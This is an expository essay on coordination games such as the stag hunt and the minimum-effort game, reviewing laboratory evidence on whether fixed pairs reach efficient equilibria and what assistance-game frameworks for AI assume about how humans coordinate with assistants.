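# Do People Reach Good Equilibria When They Coordinate Repeatedly With a Partner?

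## Coordination games and what counts as a good equilibrium

In a coordination game, two or more people choose separately, each does best by matching the others, and there is more than one way to match. Drivers play one when they choose a side of the road, and so do two software companies when they choose a technical standard for programs that customers will use together. In many of these games, one way of matching is better for everyone than the rest. Since about 1990, economists have run such games in the laboratory, usually for many rounds, to find out whether people reach the outcome that is best for everyone.

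In these games, the players have the same favourite outcome, both can see which it is, and neither has a reason to back out once both expect it. Coordinating can still be difficult because each player's best choice depends on a guess about the other's. The economist Vincent Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, wrote that such games contain no incentive problem of the usual kind, but that playing them "often involves real difficulties".

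The two software companies each earn 2 if both adopt standard H, 1 if both adopt standard L, and nothing if they differ. Game theorists call this the Hi-Lo game. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player gains by changing alone. Both companies choosing H is a Nash equilibrium, but so is both choosing L, because a company that expects the other to choose L should choose L too. *Strong Stackelberg reasoning in symmetric games* (2014) explains that their shared interest in H is not enough to get them to choose it. The first company has a reason to choose H only if it expects the second to choose H, which the second has a reason to do only if it expects the first to choose H, and so on without end. In practice, people rarely have trouble coordinating on H. The same paper cites an experiment in which more than 96% of players did so.

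When both players choose H, they reach the payoff-dominant, or efficient, equilibrium, which gives every player more than any other equilibrium does. In 1988 the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten included in their theory the axiom that rational players choose such an equilibrium when one exists. Harsanyi dropped the axiom in 1995 after thinking further about the stag hunt, a game in which the better action carries a risk.

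### The stag hunt

The stag hunt gets its name from a story in Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but anyone can catch a hare alone. The payoffs below come from *Communication in Coordination Games* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1992), in which players earned points that raised their chances of winning money in a lottery.

| Your choice | Your points if the partner plays stag | Your points if the partner plays hare |
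|---|---|---|
| Stag | 1,000 | 0 |
| Hare | 800 | 800 |

Both playing stag is an equilibrium, since switching to hare would lower a player's payoff from 1,000 to 800. Both playing hare is also an equilibrium, since switching to stag would lower a player's payoff from 800 to 0. The stag equilibrium is payoff-dominant.

Let p be the probability a player assigns to the partner playing stag. Stag earns 1,000p on average and hare earns 800 whatever the partner does, so stag is the better choice only if p is above 0.8. This means the probability of the partner playing hare must be below 0.2. This threshold is the size of stag's basin of attraction.

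A general formula appears in Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*. Write R for the payoff when both play stag, P for the payoff when both play hare, S for playing stag against hare, and T for playing hare against stag. Then:

Λ = (R − T) / (R − P)

λ = (P − S) / (R − P)

basin of attraction of stag = Λ / (Λ + λ)

Λ is what a player loses by being the only one to leave the stag equilibrium, and λ is what a player loses by being the only one to leave the hare equilibrium, each divided by the payoff difference between the two equilibria. With the payoffs above, Λ is 200/200 = 1 and λ is 800/200 = 4, which gives a basin of 1/5.

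Two of their examples show how much the basin of stag can change while the payoff from coordinating on it stays the same. In both, players get 1 each if they both choose stag and 0 each if they both choose hare, and a player who chooses hare against stag gets −1. If a player who chooses stag against hare also gets −1, the basin is 2/3. If that player gets −100, the basin is about 0.02, so stag is a mistake when the chance that the partner will choose hare is more than about 2%.

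The risk-dominant action is the better reply when a player thinks the partner is equally likely to take either action. In the 1,000/800 game, stag would then earn 500 on average and hare 800, so hare is risk-dominant. Hare would no longer be risk-dominant if it paid less than 500. In games of this form, an action is risk-dominant exactly when its basin of attraction is larger than one half.

Payoff dominance and risk dominance therefore select different equilibria here, and theorists have disagreed about which criterion should take precedence. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, used a bet to argue against simply assuming the efficient outcome. You win $10,000 if another person, with whom you cannot communicate, accepts a similar bet, and you lose $90,000 if that person declines. Accepting is worthwhile only if the other person accepts with probability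 above 0.9, and they thought many people would hesitate even after talking it over. They also considered a well-known argument for the efficient outcome, that players know they would agree on it if they could talk and can therefore reach it without talking. They thought this came close to assuming that the pair decides as a single person, when the question is how two separate people decide.

Game theory's stricter tests for ruling out implausible Nash equilibria cannot decide between the two equilibria of the stag hunt. Both are strict, meaning that a player who deviates alone ends up worse off, and strict equilibria pass all the established tests. The players face strategic uncertainty, because each knows the rules and payoffs completely but doesn't know what the other will do.

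Dal Bó and colleagues found that people choose stag more often as its basin of attraction grows, but that neither payoff dominance nor risk dominance reliably predicts the outcome. Jagau (2024), in *To Catch a Stag*, found that each criterion has its own effect on choices, but still judged that researchers cannot predict real-life coordination even in simple cases.

Devetag and Ortmann (2006) point out in *When and Why?* that the phrase "coordination failure" has been used for two different problems, which are clearer with separate names. Coordination failure is settling on an equilibrium that is worse for everyone than another available one, as when both players hunt hare. Miscoordination is choosing actions that do not form any equilibrium, as when one hunts stag and the other hare. In the stag hunt, players earn fewer points in total from a round of miscoordination than from a round of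 coordination failure. Two hare players collect 1,600 points between them, while a stag player and a hare player collect 800, all of which goes to the one who chose hare.

### The minimum-effort game

The other standard game has seven actions instead of two, and any number of people can play it. In the version of van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, each player picks an effort from 1 to 7. The lowest effort in the group limits what everyone gets, as the slowest worker limits a production line, and each player pays for their own effort:

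payoff = $0.20 × lowest effort in the group − $0.10 × own effort + $0.60

The formula gives these payoffs in dollars. The blank cells cannot occur, because the lowest effort is never above one's own.

| Own effort | Lowest is 1 | Lowest is 2 | Lowest is 3 | Lowest is 4 | Lowest is 5 | Lowest is 6 | Lowest is 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | | | | | | |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.80 | | | | | |
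| 3 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 | | | | |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 | | | |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.10 | | |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.20 | |
| 7 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.30 |

Any effort level is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it. A player who goes one step above the rest pays another $0.10 and gets nothing for it, while one who goes a step below saves $0.10 but loses $0.20 because the minimum falls. The seven equilibria lie on the diagonal, from $0.70 each at effort 1 to $1.30 each at effort 7.

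Effort 7 is also the riskiest choice. It earns $1.30 if everyone else chooses 7 but $0.10 if a single person chooses 1, whereas effort 1 earns a sure $0.70. With one partner who plays 7 with probability p and 1 otherwise, effort 7 earns an average of 1.30p + 0.10(1 − p), or 0.10 + 1.20p, which is more than 0.70 when p is above 0.5. Real partners may also choose efforts in between. A player then maximizes expected earnings by going up a step as long as the partner is more likely than not to choose that step or higher.

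So a pair in this game faces a hurdle of 0.5, compared with 0.8 in the 1,000/800 stag hunt. If pairs do better in one game than in the other, the payoffs alone could explain the difference.

Group size matters far more. With 13 others, effort 7 pays off only if all 13 choose it. If each independently chooses 7 with probability p and otherwise chooses 1, the probability that all 13 choose 7 is p¹³, which exceeds 0.5 only when p is above about 0.95. A player who thought each of the others was 90% likely to choose 7 would put the chance that all 13 do so at about 25%, and would expect to earn roughly 40 cents from effort 7. Crawford observed that most people seem to regard the highest effort as a good bet in small groups and a bad one in large groups, and that these beliefs are self-confirming. Evidence from groups of 14 or so is therefore a poor guide to what two people will do.

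### Playing again, with the same partner or a new one

Experimenters repeat these games in two main ways: fixed matching, where people play every round with the same partner or group, and random matching, where partners are redrawn from a pool each round. *Coordination via correlation*, an experimental study that used both, treats each round under random matching as like a one-shot game. This is only roughly true in a small pool, since the same two people may meet several times. Dal Bó and colleagues suspect that these repeat meetings help explain why people chose stag at different rates in different experiments with a basin of 0.2.

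Partners who play together repeatedly share a history, so they can use the last round's outcome as a precedent to predict the next one. People who are randomly matched also learn from experience, but they learn about the pool of players, and their next partner may have seen different outcomes. Precedent can also hurt a pair. If both hunted hare last time, each has new evidence that the other will hunt hare again.

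A player can also influence a fixed partner's future choices. Suppose a pair has been hunting hare, and one player switches to stag for a round in the hope that the other will follow. The player who switches loses 800 points that round. If the partner follows in the next round, each then earns 200 more per round than before, so the first player breaks even after four rounds. The loss is recovered faster in the minimum-effort game. In a pair at effort 1, jumping to 7 costs $0.60, and if the partner jumps too, the first player earns $0.60 more in every later round and breaks even after one. Under random matching, most of the benefit would go to the partner's later partners. In a group of 14 at effort 1, no single person can raise the minimum.

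However, the partner has to be able to see the attempt. In the minimum-effort pairs of van Huyck and colleagues, players learned only the lower of the two efforts after each round, so someone who chose effort 1 could not tell whether the partner had chosen 1 or 7. Even so, Crawford made an exception only for fixed pairs when he judged that people in these experiments used history mainly to predict the others, not to influence them.

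The good outcome is still not certain, because hunting hare in every round is also an equilibrium of the repeated game. Players also have far more possible plans for a whole series of rounds than choices in a single round. Crawford thought that analysing the series as one big game makes the coordination problem worse, because it requires assuming that the players' expectations agree from the start.

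### Three questions about repeated play

The question of whether people "learn to coordinate" can combine several questions: whether players settle on choices that form an equilibrium, whether that equilibrium is the best one, and how many rounds that takes.

A pair can reach the best equilibrium and still earn less than a pair that never does. If two players hunt hare from the first round, they settle immediately on the worse equilibrium, and each earns 16,000 points over 20 rounds. Another pair might fail to coordinate for eight rounds, taking turns at stag while the partner plays hare, and then hunt stag together for the remaining 12. They reach the best equilibrium but earn only 15,200 points each. Over 40 rounds, the slower pair would earn more, with 35,200 points each against 32,000 for the pair that always hunted hare. Whether reaching the best equilibrium raises a pair's total therefore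 depends on how long they take to reach it and how many rounds remain.

These questions matter for AI assistance because some theories of it describe a coordination problem and then assume a lot about how the human handles it. In an assistance game, a human and an assistant share one reward, but only the human knows what the reward depends on. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to compute the best pair of policies for such a game. They described this pair as the best the two can do if they coordinate perfectly beforehand, and wrote that a real system would have to deal with strategic uncertainty. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, studied repeated play, in which the two must learn to work together, and proved guarantees for their total reward.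 The stag hunt is not an exact model of an assistance game, since a human and an assistant who share a reward never end up with 800 for one and nothing for the other. But they can still settle on a worse way of working together than they need to, or take a long time to find a better one. The 2026 guarantees cover a human who follows a particular learning algorithm, and only evidence about people can show whether they learn in any such way.

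## What assistance frameworks assume about the human

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the assistance game in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Only the human knows the value of θ, a parameter that captures what they want, but both players know how likely each value was before the game began. At each step, the human and the robot see the state of the world, choose their actions, and then see each other's. They share a reward that depends on the state, both actions and θ.

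A joint policy gives the human one rule and the robot another. The optimal joint policy is the pair of rules with the highest expected total reward, counting later rewards for less. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that finding this pair is equivalent to solving a planning problem for one imaginary coordinator, who sees only what both players see and tells each of them what to do. The coordinator doesn't know θ, so it has to tell the human what to do for each possible value of θ. Because θ is the only thing the players don't both know, finding the optimal joint policy is far easier than computing optimal play in cooperative games generally, though it can still be very hard.

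In their example, a human and a robot make office supplies. The human goes first and can make two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot can then make 90 of either item or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. A human with θ = 0.49 slightly prefers staples and, working alone, would make two, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. But two staples would lead the robot to make 90 more, worth 45.9, while one of each would lead it to make 50 of each, worth 50. The human therefore does better by giving up 0.02 and making one of each. In the optimal equilibrium, the human does this whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 and 0.55).

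The same payoffs also allow a worse equilibrium. Suppose the robot treats two paperclips as a request for staples, and two staples as a request for paperclips. A human who wants only staples should then make two worthless paperclips, because the 90 staples that follow are worth far more than the two they gave up. Each player is doing the best they can given the other's rule, but they earn 90 when they could have earned 92. Few people would fall into this habit with staples, but it is easier to imagine when the human's actions have no obvious meaning.

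Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used the optimal pair of policies as a benchmark and did not claim that people find it. They left choosing among several optimal pairs to later work, and wrote that programming both players to follow a set policy is "clearly infeasible in reality". Anyone building an assistant still has to assume something about the human it will work with, and researchers' assumptions differ widely.

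### A human who plays the optimal part

The most demanding assumption is that the human plays their half of the optimal pair. In the office-supplies game, this means teaching the robot by making one of each because of what the robot will conclude from it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected experienced users to behave this way. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) introduced a much faster way to compute solutions. In the larger games solved this way, the human again taught and the robot interpreted the human's actions as teaching. The method can also handle humans who are not fully rational. But the human's teaching in these solutions was computed, and real people may or may not do it.

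Teaching can help a great deal when it works, as Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, showed with a block-building game. A human and a robot take turns adding blocks, and two blocks already stand in a stack. If the human wants shape A, the next block has to go beside the stack. If they want shape B, one block goes beside the stack and one on top, in either order. The human wants A and puts a block beside the stack. A robot that assumes the human builds as if alone will consider this move certain under A and 50% likely under B. If its initial probability for A was b, the new probability is

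b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b)

With b = 0.3, this is only 0.46, so the robot still assigns B a higher probability and puts the last block on top. No move by the human would have prevented it.

A robot that expects the human to teach also infers that a human who wanted B would have put the block on top, which only B allows, so a block on the side means A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proved that when every goal can be matched to a distinguishing action in this way, a human who anticipates a literal-minded robot and a robot that anticipates such a human already form an optimal equilibrium, so neither has to reason about the other any further.

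People don't seem to teach reliably enough for a robot to count on it. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) used data from an earlier experiment in which 60 people steered through a grid to a goal worth 10 points. Each of the three types of tile was either safe or deducted 2 points, so there were eight possible sets of rewards. Some participants earned points only for their own route. Others also earned the points that another person would score after seeing the route, which gave them a reason to teach.

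Milli and Dragan had two simulated robots guess the rewards from these routes. The literal robot assumed that people were choosing good routes for themselves, and the pedagogic robot assumed that they were teaching. The pedagogic robot did worst with people who had no reason to teach. It also did no better than the literal robot with people who did have a reason, even though its model of teaching predicted their behavior fairly well. This is probably because some people teach more than others, and a wrong assumption about a person harms the pedagogic robot's performance more than the literal robot's.

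They also proved that in a game with shared rewards, a teaching human with a literal robot does at least as well as a literal human, who doesn't teach, with a pedagogic robot. Teaching is by definition an improvement given a literal robot, so the pair does at least as well as it would if the human didn't teach. And if the human doesn't teach, the literal robot is the best possible partner, so replacing it with a pedagogic one can't help.

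Lazarski and Fernández Fisac replied that a robot that expects teaching is more responsive to small cues, which gives the human more control whether or not the robot's model of them is accurate. The grid experiment can't show whether people would learn to use that control. Its participants showed a route to a later learner and didn't work with one robot over repeated rounds, so they had no chance to learn how it interpreted them.

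### A fixed model of the human

Another approach is to build a model that predicts what people do, hold it fixed, and train the assistant to play a best response to it, meaning the policy that gets the most reward with that model as a partner. This removes the coordination problem during training, because only the assistant's policy is still changing.

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) uses an assistance game based on Minecraft. The human sees the plan of a house, the assistant doesn't, and both can place and break blocks. A correct change scores 1 and an incorrect one scores −1. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, compared with fewer than 20 possible goals in earlier assistance games. The assistant uses a neural network to predict the house and the human's next action, and it learned by searching through what might happen next.

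The researchers compared eight models of the human. Two used reinforcement learning to build the house as efficiently as possible. Three imitated five people recorded over 18 sessions, half of which were played alone and half with an experienced player helping. The other three combined imitation with planning ahead. The table below shows both reinforcement learning models and, from each of the other two groups, the version trained on all 18 sessions. Prediction error is the cross-entropy between the model's predictions and the actions of people building alone, and lower is better.

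| Model of the human | Prediction error | House built after 5 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient builder (PPO) | 12.23 | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| Efficient builder (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 17% | 41% | 71% |
| Imitation with planning | 1.98 | 44% | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 80% | 95% |

The efficient builders were much faster than people and predicted people's actions badly. When Laidlaw and colleagues tested each assistant with all eight models, those trained with the efficient builders did worst. This is evidence against assuming that people are near-optimal at the task itself. The comparison doesn't test the optimal joint policy, because the efficient builders had learned to build alone and had no reason to teach.

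The assistant trained with imitation and planning reduced the simulated human's building actions from 245 to 179 and built about 26% of the house itself. An assistant that learned by imitating people, including an expert helper, reduced the human's actions only to 241.

Sixteen people then tried the assistants. Each built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in varying order, once alone, once with each of the two assistants and once with an expert human helper. They rated the helpfulness of the AssistanceZero assistant 3.1 on a five-point scale, the imitating assistant 1.7 and the human expert 4.0. They needed significantly fewer building actions with the AssistanceZero assistant than alone. Participants were impressed by how it learned from corrections. After someone broke one or two wrong blocks, it would break others like them.

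This is good evidence that an assistant can help people without assuming that they play optimally. But each participant built only one house with each assistant, so the study can't show whether a pair would settle into good or bad habits over many houses. The training method doesn't address this either, because the model of the human stays the same however long the assistant trains with it.

Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, let the human respond to the assistant instead. At the start of each episode, the assistant commits to a policy, and the human sees it before choosing their own. For example, the human might be trying to reach a target in a maze while the assistant, which doesn't know where the target is, decides which doors to unlock. The human either responds optimally or makes mistakes, and mistakes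 that lose more reward are less likely. Since the human knows what the assistant will do, they face no strategic uncertainty.

### A human who is still learning what they want

All of these humans know their own goal. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a human who has to discover theirs. In a bandit problem, a player repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, without knowing their average rewards. In each round of the assisted version, the human suggests an arm and the assistant pulls either that arm or another one. The human sees which arm the assistant pulled and what the reward was, but the assistant never sees the reward.

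If the human knew which arm was best and only made occasional mistakes, the assistant could pull whichever arm the human had suggested most often. This rule can fail permanently when the human is still learning. Suppose one arm is familiar, and the other is better on average but gives a low reward the first time. A human who always suggests the arm with the best record returns to the familiar one, and the assistant keeps pulling it. Neither gets the evidence that would change the human's mind, so they stay stuck, much like two players who keep hunting hare. The assistant can prevent this by occasionally pulling every arm, less and less often over time, provided that the human suggests the arm with the best record more often than any other.

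Chan and colleagues also found that people who learn well alone are not necessarily the easiest to assist. A human who repeats an arm after a win and switches after a loss will never stop returning to bad arms when playing alone. But each suggestion this human makes reveals whether the last pull paid off, so an assistant that knows the rule can work out every reward. In simulations with four arms and 50 rounds, this human and a trained assistant scored an average of 3.5 points less than they would have by always pulling the best arm. The best learning rule they tested without an assistant fell short by 3.2 points.

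The assistant has to know which rule the human is using, though. The win-stay, lose-shift human gained 3.75 points from an assistant with the right model, but lost 1.97 when the assistant assumed that the human already knew the best arm. Another simulated human usually suggested the arm with the best record and sometimes picked at random. This human gained 2.13 points when the assistant had the right model, but lost 2.18 when its model was based on Thompson sampling, a different standard learning rule. A wrong model did not always do harm, since an assistant trained with this second human helped all four imperfect learners. Chan and colleagues called the lack of real human behavior a significant limitation. Their simulated humans also learned only about the arms, not about how the assistant responds to suggestions.

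### A human who runs a learning algorithm

In the 2026 game of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, the two play for T rounds, and the human knows what they want in each one. The human's preferences may change from round to round, but the whole sequence is fixed before play begins. Each round has three steps:

1. The human sees their preference for the round and takes an action.
2. The assistant sees the action, but not the preference, and responds with an action of its own.
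3. Both receive the same reward, between 0 and 1.

The human knows the preference, so they can work out what every pair of actions would have earned. The assistant sees only the reward for the pair the two of them played, which is still more information than the assistant in the bandit game gets.

A human policy assigns an action to each preference, and an assistant policy assigns a response to each human action. The human's action can therefore affect the reward directly and also tell the assistant something about the preference. Assistance regret compares the pair's total with that of the best fixed joint policy, chosen with hindsight:

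α-assistance regret = α × (total for the best fixed joint policy) − (total the pair earned)

With α = 1, regret compares the pair's reward with the full reward of the best fixed policy. The theorems use α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, and show that regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. In the long run, the pair therefore earns on average at least about 63% of what the best fixed policy would. If that policy earned 1 in every round, the pair could earn about 0.37 less per round forever and still satisfy the guarantee, though it may do much better.

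#### Why the guarantee stops at 63%

The number of joint policies grows very quickly with the number of preferences and actions. With three preferences and three actions for each player, there are 27 human policies and 27 assistant policies, which make 729 pairs. A computer can check all of these, but with ten preferences and ten actions there are 10²⁰ pairs.

Finding the best joint policy is computationally hard even when the human's action is purely a message. With k possible messages, the assistant can prepare k different responses, each of which suits some preferences and not others. The best joint policy uses the k responses that together suit the most preferences. Choosing them is the maximum coverage problem, and guaranteeing more than 1 − 1/e of the best possible coverage is NP-hard.

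Ananthakrishnan and colleagues extended this result to learning. If a fast learning algorithm could guarantee a larger share, someone could run it on random preferences for long enough and check whether any joint policy it tried scored above the 63% threshold. This would be a fast randomized way to solve an NP-hard problem, which would imply that RP = NP. NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proof of "yes". RP contains those that a randomized algorithm can solve quickly without ever wrongly answering "yes". Most computer scientists believe the two classes differ. The limit applies to algorithms that have to stay fast as games grow, so it doesn't rule out a pair doing better in a small game.

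#### How the human's algorithm works

The human plans as if they controlled both players. Before each round, they use all the preferences they have seen so far to choose a policy for themselves and one for the assistant, then follow their own. Once the assistant's responses are chosen, the human's best action for each preference is easy to find, so the human only has to plan a good set of responses. Each response adds less value when the set already contains other good ones, and fast approximate methods exist for problems with this property.

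The assistant doesn't know the human's plan. For each human action, it runs a separate learning algorithm that tries responses, measures their rewards and adapts when the best response changes. If the human keeps to one policy for long enough, the assistant learns to respond well to it. When the human's plan changes, some of what the assistant has learned becomes out of date, and it has to relearn those responses.

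The pair's regret has two main parts: the plan's loss relative to the benchmark, and the assistant's loss while it catches up with changes in the plan. Ignoring logarithms and the number of actions, the plan loses about √T and changes about √T times. An assistant following p changes loses about √(T × p). Substituting √T for p gives T^(3/4), the rate in the first theorem.

Over 10,000 rounds, T^(3/4) is 1,000, but the full bound includes other large factors. With three actions for each player, its main term is about 9 × T^(3/4) × log(3T), times an unspecified constant. If the constant is 1, the bound is larger than the most the pair could earn until they have played more than a billion rounds. The algorithms may learn much faster, but the theorem guarantees nothing useful about the first 50 or 100 rounds with a new assistant.

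A second theorem improves the rate to √T, which is 100 over 10,000 rounds. It requires the human and the assistant to agree beforehand on a code that translates sequences of human actions into assistant policies. A random sequence that both know signals that a new policy is coming. When the plan changes, the human plays the signal and then spells out the assistant's new policy. With three actions each and 10,000 rounds, the signal takes 17 rounds and the policy takes three. The human's actions in those 20 rounds are unrelated to their current preferences, but afterwards the assistant can follow the new plan immediately. No algorithm can improve on √T by more than logarithmic factors. Whether a pair can achieve this rate without first agreeing on a code is an open question.

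Both theorems also require the preferences to be fixed in advance. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues showed why with a game in which the assistant has to guess which of three preferences the human has, but the human has only two messages. A fixed joint policy can always serve the two most common preferences, which earns at least 2/3 per round. The human and the assistant randomize separately, so in every round there is some preference that the assistant will guess with a probability of at most 1/2. An opponent who has studied how the pair has played can choose that preference each time, which keeps the pair at least 1/6 per round below the best fixed policy, however long they play. Real preferences are unlikely to be chosen by such an opponent, but they may well depend on what the assistant did before, and the theorems don't cover that case.

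### What the guarantee asks of a person

The theorems show only that algorithms with these guarantees exist, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues ran no experiments with people. A designer who wants to rely on the guarantees needs a human who does roughly the following, though someone who behaves quite differently might also do well with an assistant. Each item can be compared with how people behave.

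1. The human works out both halves of a good joint policy. This means remembering past preferences and calculating what untried pairs of actions would have earned. Someone who does this should take forgone payoffs into account as fully as the payoffs they received, and shouldn't need to stumble on a good outcome before aiming for it.

2. The human doesn't adjust the plan to what the assistant has been doing. The plan depends on past preferences, and the assistant's past actions play no part in it. In a stag hunt, the equivalent would be to keep hunting stag however often the partner hunted hare. People who treat the last round as a precedent, and match what their partner did, are doing something else.

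3. The human changes the plan rarely. The number of changes has to grow more slowly than the number of rounds, so a person's policy should stay the same for longer and longer stretches. Switching after every bad round would break this condition.

4. The human tolerates early losses. The assistant responds badly at first, and may do so again after each change of plan. If the human abandons a good policy because it hasn't paid off yet, the assistant can't finish learning it. Persisting may look like strategic teaching, which is accepting a loss now to change what the partner will do later, but the algorithm doesn't require the human to predict how the assistant learns.

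5. The human knows what they want in every round, and what they want doesn't depend on how earlier rounds went. The learners in the bandit game would fail the first half of this condition.

6. For the faster rate, the human also agrees on a code with the assistant beforehand, remembers it, and gives up rounds of useful play to send messages in it. People who have no such code would have to invent one as they play, and the theorem doesn't say how long that would take.

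## Minimum-effort experiments with fixed pairs, changing partners and groups

In 1990, Van Huyck and colleagues had undergraduates at Texas A&M University play the minimum-effort game, first in a large group and then in pairs. Economists mostly cite the experiment for its large groups, which fell quickly to the worst equilibrium. Most of the pairs that stayed together reached the best equilibrium, even though their members had just played in those large groups.

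### The 1990 experiment

Each session had 14 to 16 students, who played up to four versions of the game and heard about each one only when it was about to begin. They could not talk. After every round they learned the lowest effort in their group or pair and, with minor exceptions, nothing else. According to Crawford, students could earn between $5.74 and $35.30 in a typical two-hour session.

| Who played together | Cost of each step of effort | What happened |
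|---|---|---|
| All 14 to 16 | $0.10 | 72% chose effort 1 by round 10 |
| All 14 to 16 | Nothing | 84% chose effort 7 at once, 96% by round 5 |
| All 14 to 16 | $0.10 | 84% chose effort 1 by round 5 |
| Pairs, new partner each round | $0.10 | No clear trend |
| Pairs, same partner throughout | $0.10 | 90% chose effort 7 within seven rounds |

In the first version, students started with widely different efforts. Weber notes in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (2006) that after the third round the lowest effort was 1 in all seven sessions. One cautious person per session could have caused that. The others then followed, which made sense because high effort is wasted when someone else chooses 1.

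The second version made effort free, so choosing 7 could never earn less than choosing a lower number, and nearly everyone chose 7. The students therefore understood the payoff table and wanted the money. They had chosen lower numbers before because somebody else might choose low. But about one person in 25 still chose below 7 in the fifth round, which is enough to lower the minimum in some groups of 15.

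The students mostly chose effort 7 in the five rounds before the cost came back, but once it did, they fell to effort 1 faster than they had the first time.

Seeing everyone's choices would probably not have helped much. In a few sessions the experimenters announced every effort, and Crawford concluded from these that full announcements would have changed little. In *Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games*, Riedl, Rohde and Strobel (2011) used the same payoff table for 30 rounds with fixed groups of 8 and 24, whose members could look up everyone's past efforts. Some groups of 8 reached the best equilibrium at times, but no group of 24 did. Groups of both sizes drifted towards the bad equilibria over time.

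### Why keeping the same partner made a difference

The fixed and changing pairs had the same payoffs, and the players in both had previously played in the large groups. A result in Crawford's (1997) *Learning Dynamics, Lock-In, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games* helps explain why effort in the changing pairs did not trend up or down. Raising effort by a step increases a player's expected payoff only if the partner is more likely than not to have reached that level already. With a random partner, this means more than half the pool must have reached it, so the best choice is the pool's median effort. If everyone moves towards the median, the median stays where it is.

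A single round gave the fixed pairs no stronger reason to raise their effort, yet most of them did, so something about meeting the same person again must have caused this. One plausible explanation is that the player with the lower effort knows that the partner chose at least as much, and can test for more by going up a step. This earns an extra $0.10 if the partner is higher and loses $0.10 if the partner is at the same level and stays there. The player with the higher effort learns exactly what the partner chose and can decide whether to wait. Both pieces of information are nearly useless with a new partner every round. The experiment did not test whether the students thought this way, and some may just have been trying to lead their partners to higher effort.

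### How often fixed pairs succeed

The 90% figure is a percentage of people, while Weber reports that 12 of 14 pairs (86%) reached the best equilibrium. The two figures are compatible, since one member of a pair can choose 7 while the other doesn't.

There were only fourteen pairs. If they were a random sample, the usual 95% interval for the true success rate would run from about 60% to 96%. The students had also watched a large group collapse twice in earlier rounds, which could have made them pessimistic about each other or eager to avoid a third collapse.

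Camerer and Knez replicated the result in 2000, which suggests that it was not due to chance. Weber combined their pairs with the original ones, for 37 in total. The lowest effort in the fifth round was 7 in 86% of these pairs, with a narrower 95% interval of roughly 72% to 94%. It was 1 in two pairs and between 1 and 7 in the other three. The table below gives Weber's figures for different group sizes, all from games with seven effort levels.

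| Group size | Number of groups | Lowest effort was 7 in round 5 | Lowest effort was 1 in round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 | 5 | 0% | 100% |
| 9 | 2 | 0% | 100% |
| 14 to 16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

The largest drop comes when a third person is added, partly because of arithmetic. If the alternative is effort 1, choosing 7 has the higher expected payoff with one partner only if that partner is more than 50% likely to choose 7, but with two partners, each has to be more than about 71% likely. Knez and Camerer, who ran many of the three-person groups, thought beliefs also become harder to manage. A player in a pair only has to think about what the other expects of them, while a player in a group of three also has to think about what the other two expect of each other.

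Groups of four can do badly even with many more rounds. Gärtner, Östling and Tebbe (2023), in *Do we all coordinate in the long run?*, studied 78 fixed groups in Copenhagen, and only seven finished at the best equilibrium. The average first choice was fairly high, at about 5, but the average group's lowest first choice was between 2.5 and 2.8, so most groups had a low minimum from the first round. Each step of effort also cost two thirds of what it could earn, compared with half in the 1990 game.

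Results may also depend on who is playing. An earlier experiment by Engelmann and Normann found that Danish participants were unusually good at reaching the best equilibrium, which is one reason Gärtner and colleagues made effort expensive. In the later experiment, groups with more Danes did no better. The only trait that significantly predicted a group's final effort was its average score on the cognitive reflection test, a short set of questions whose obvious answers are wrong.

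### What happens when effort costs more or less

Almost all the evidence on fixed pairs comes from slight variations on one payoff table. Goeree and Holt (2005), in *An experimental study of costly coordination*, varied the cost of effort, but their participants changed partners every round. Sixty students at the University of Virginia, in six sessions of ten, chose any effort between 110 and 170 in each of ten rounds. Each student earned the lower of the pair's two efforts, in cents, minus a cost for their own effort, and then saw their partner's choice.

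In half of the sessions, each unit of effort cost a quarter of a cent. Choosing 170 instead of 110 gained a player 45 cents if the partner chose 170 and lost 15 cents if the partner chose 110. In the other half, each unit cost three quarters of a cent, so the possible gain was 15 cents and the possible loss was 45 cents. At either cost, any effort level is an equilibrium if both partners choose it, and the best equilibrium is for both to choose 170.

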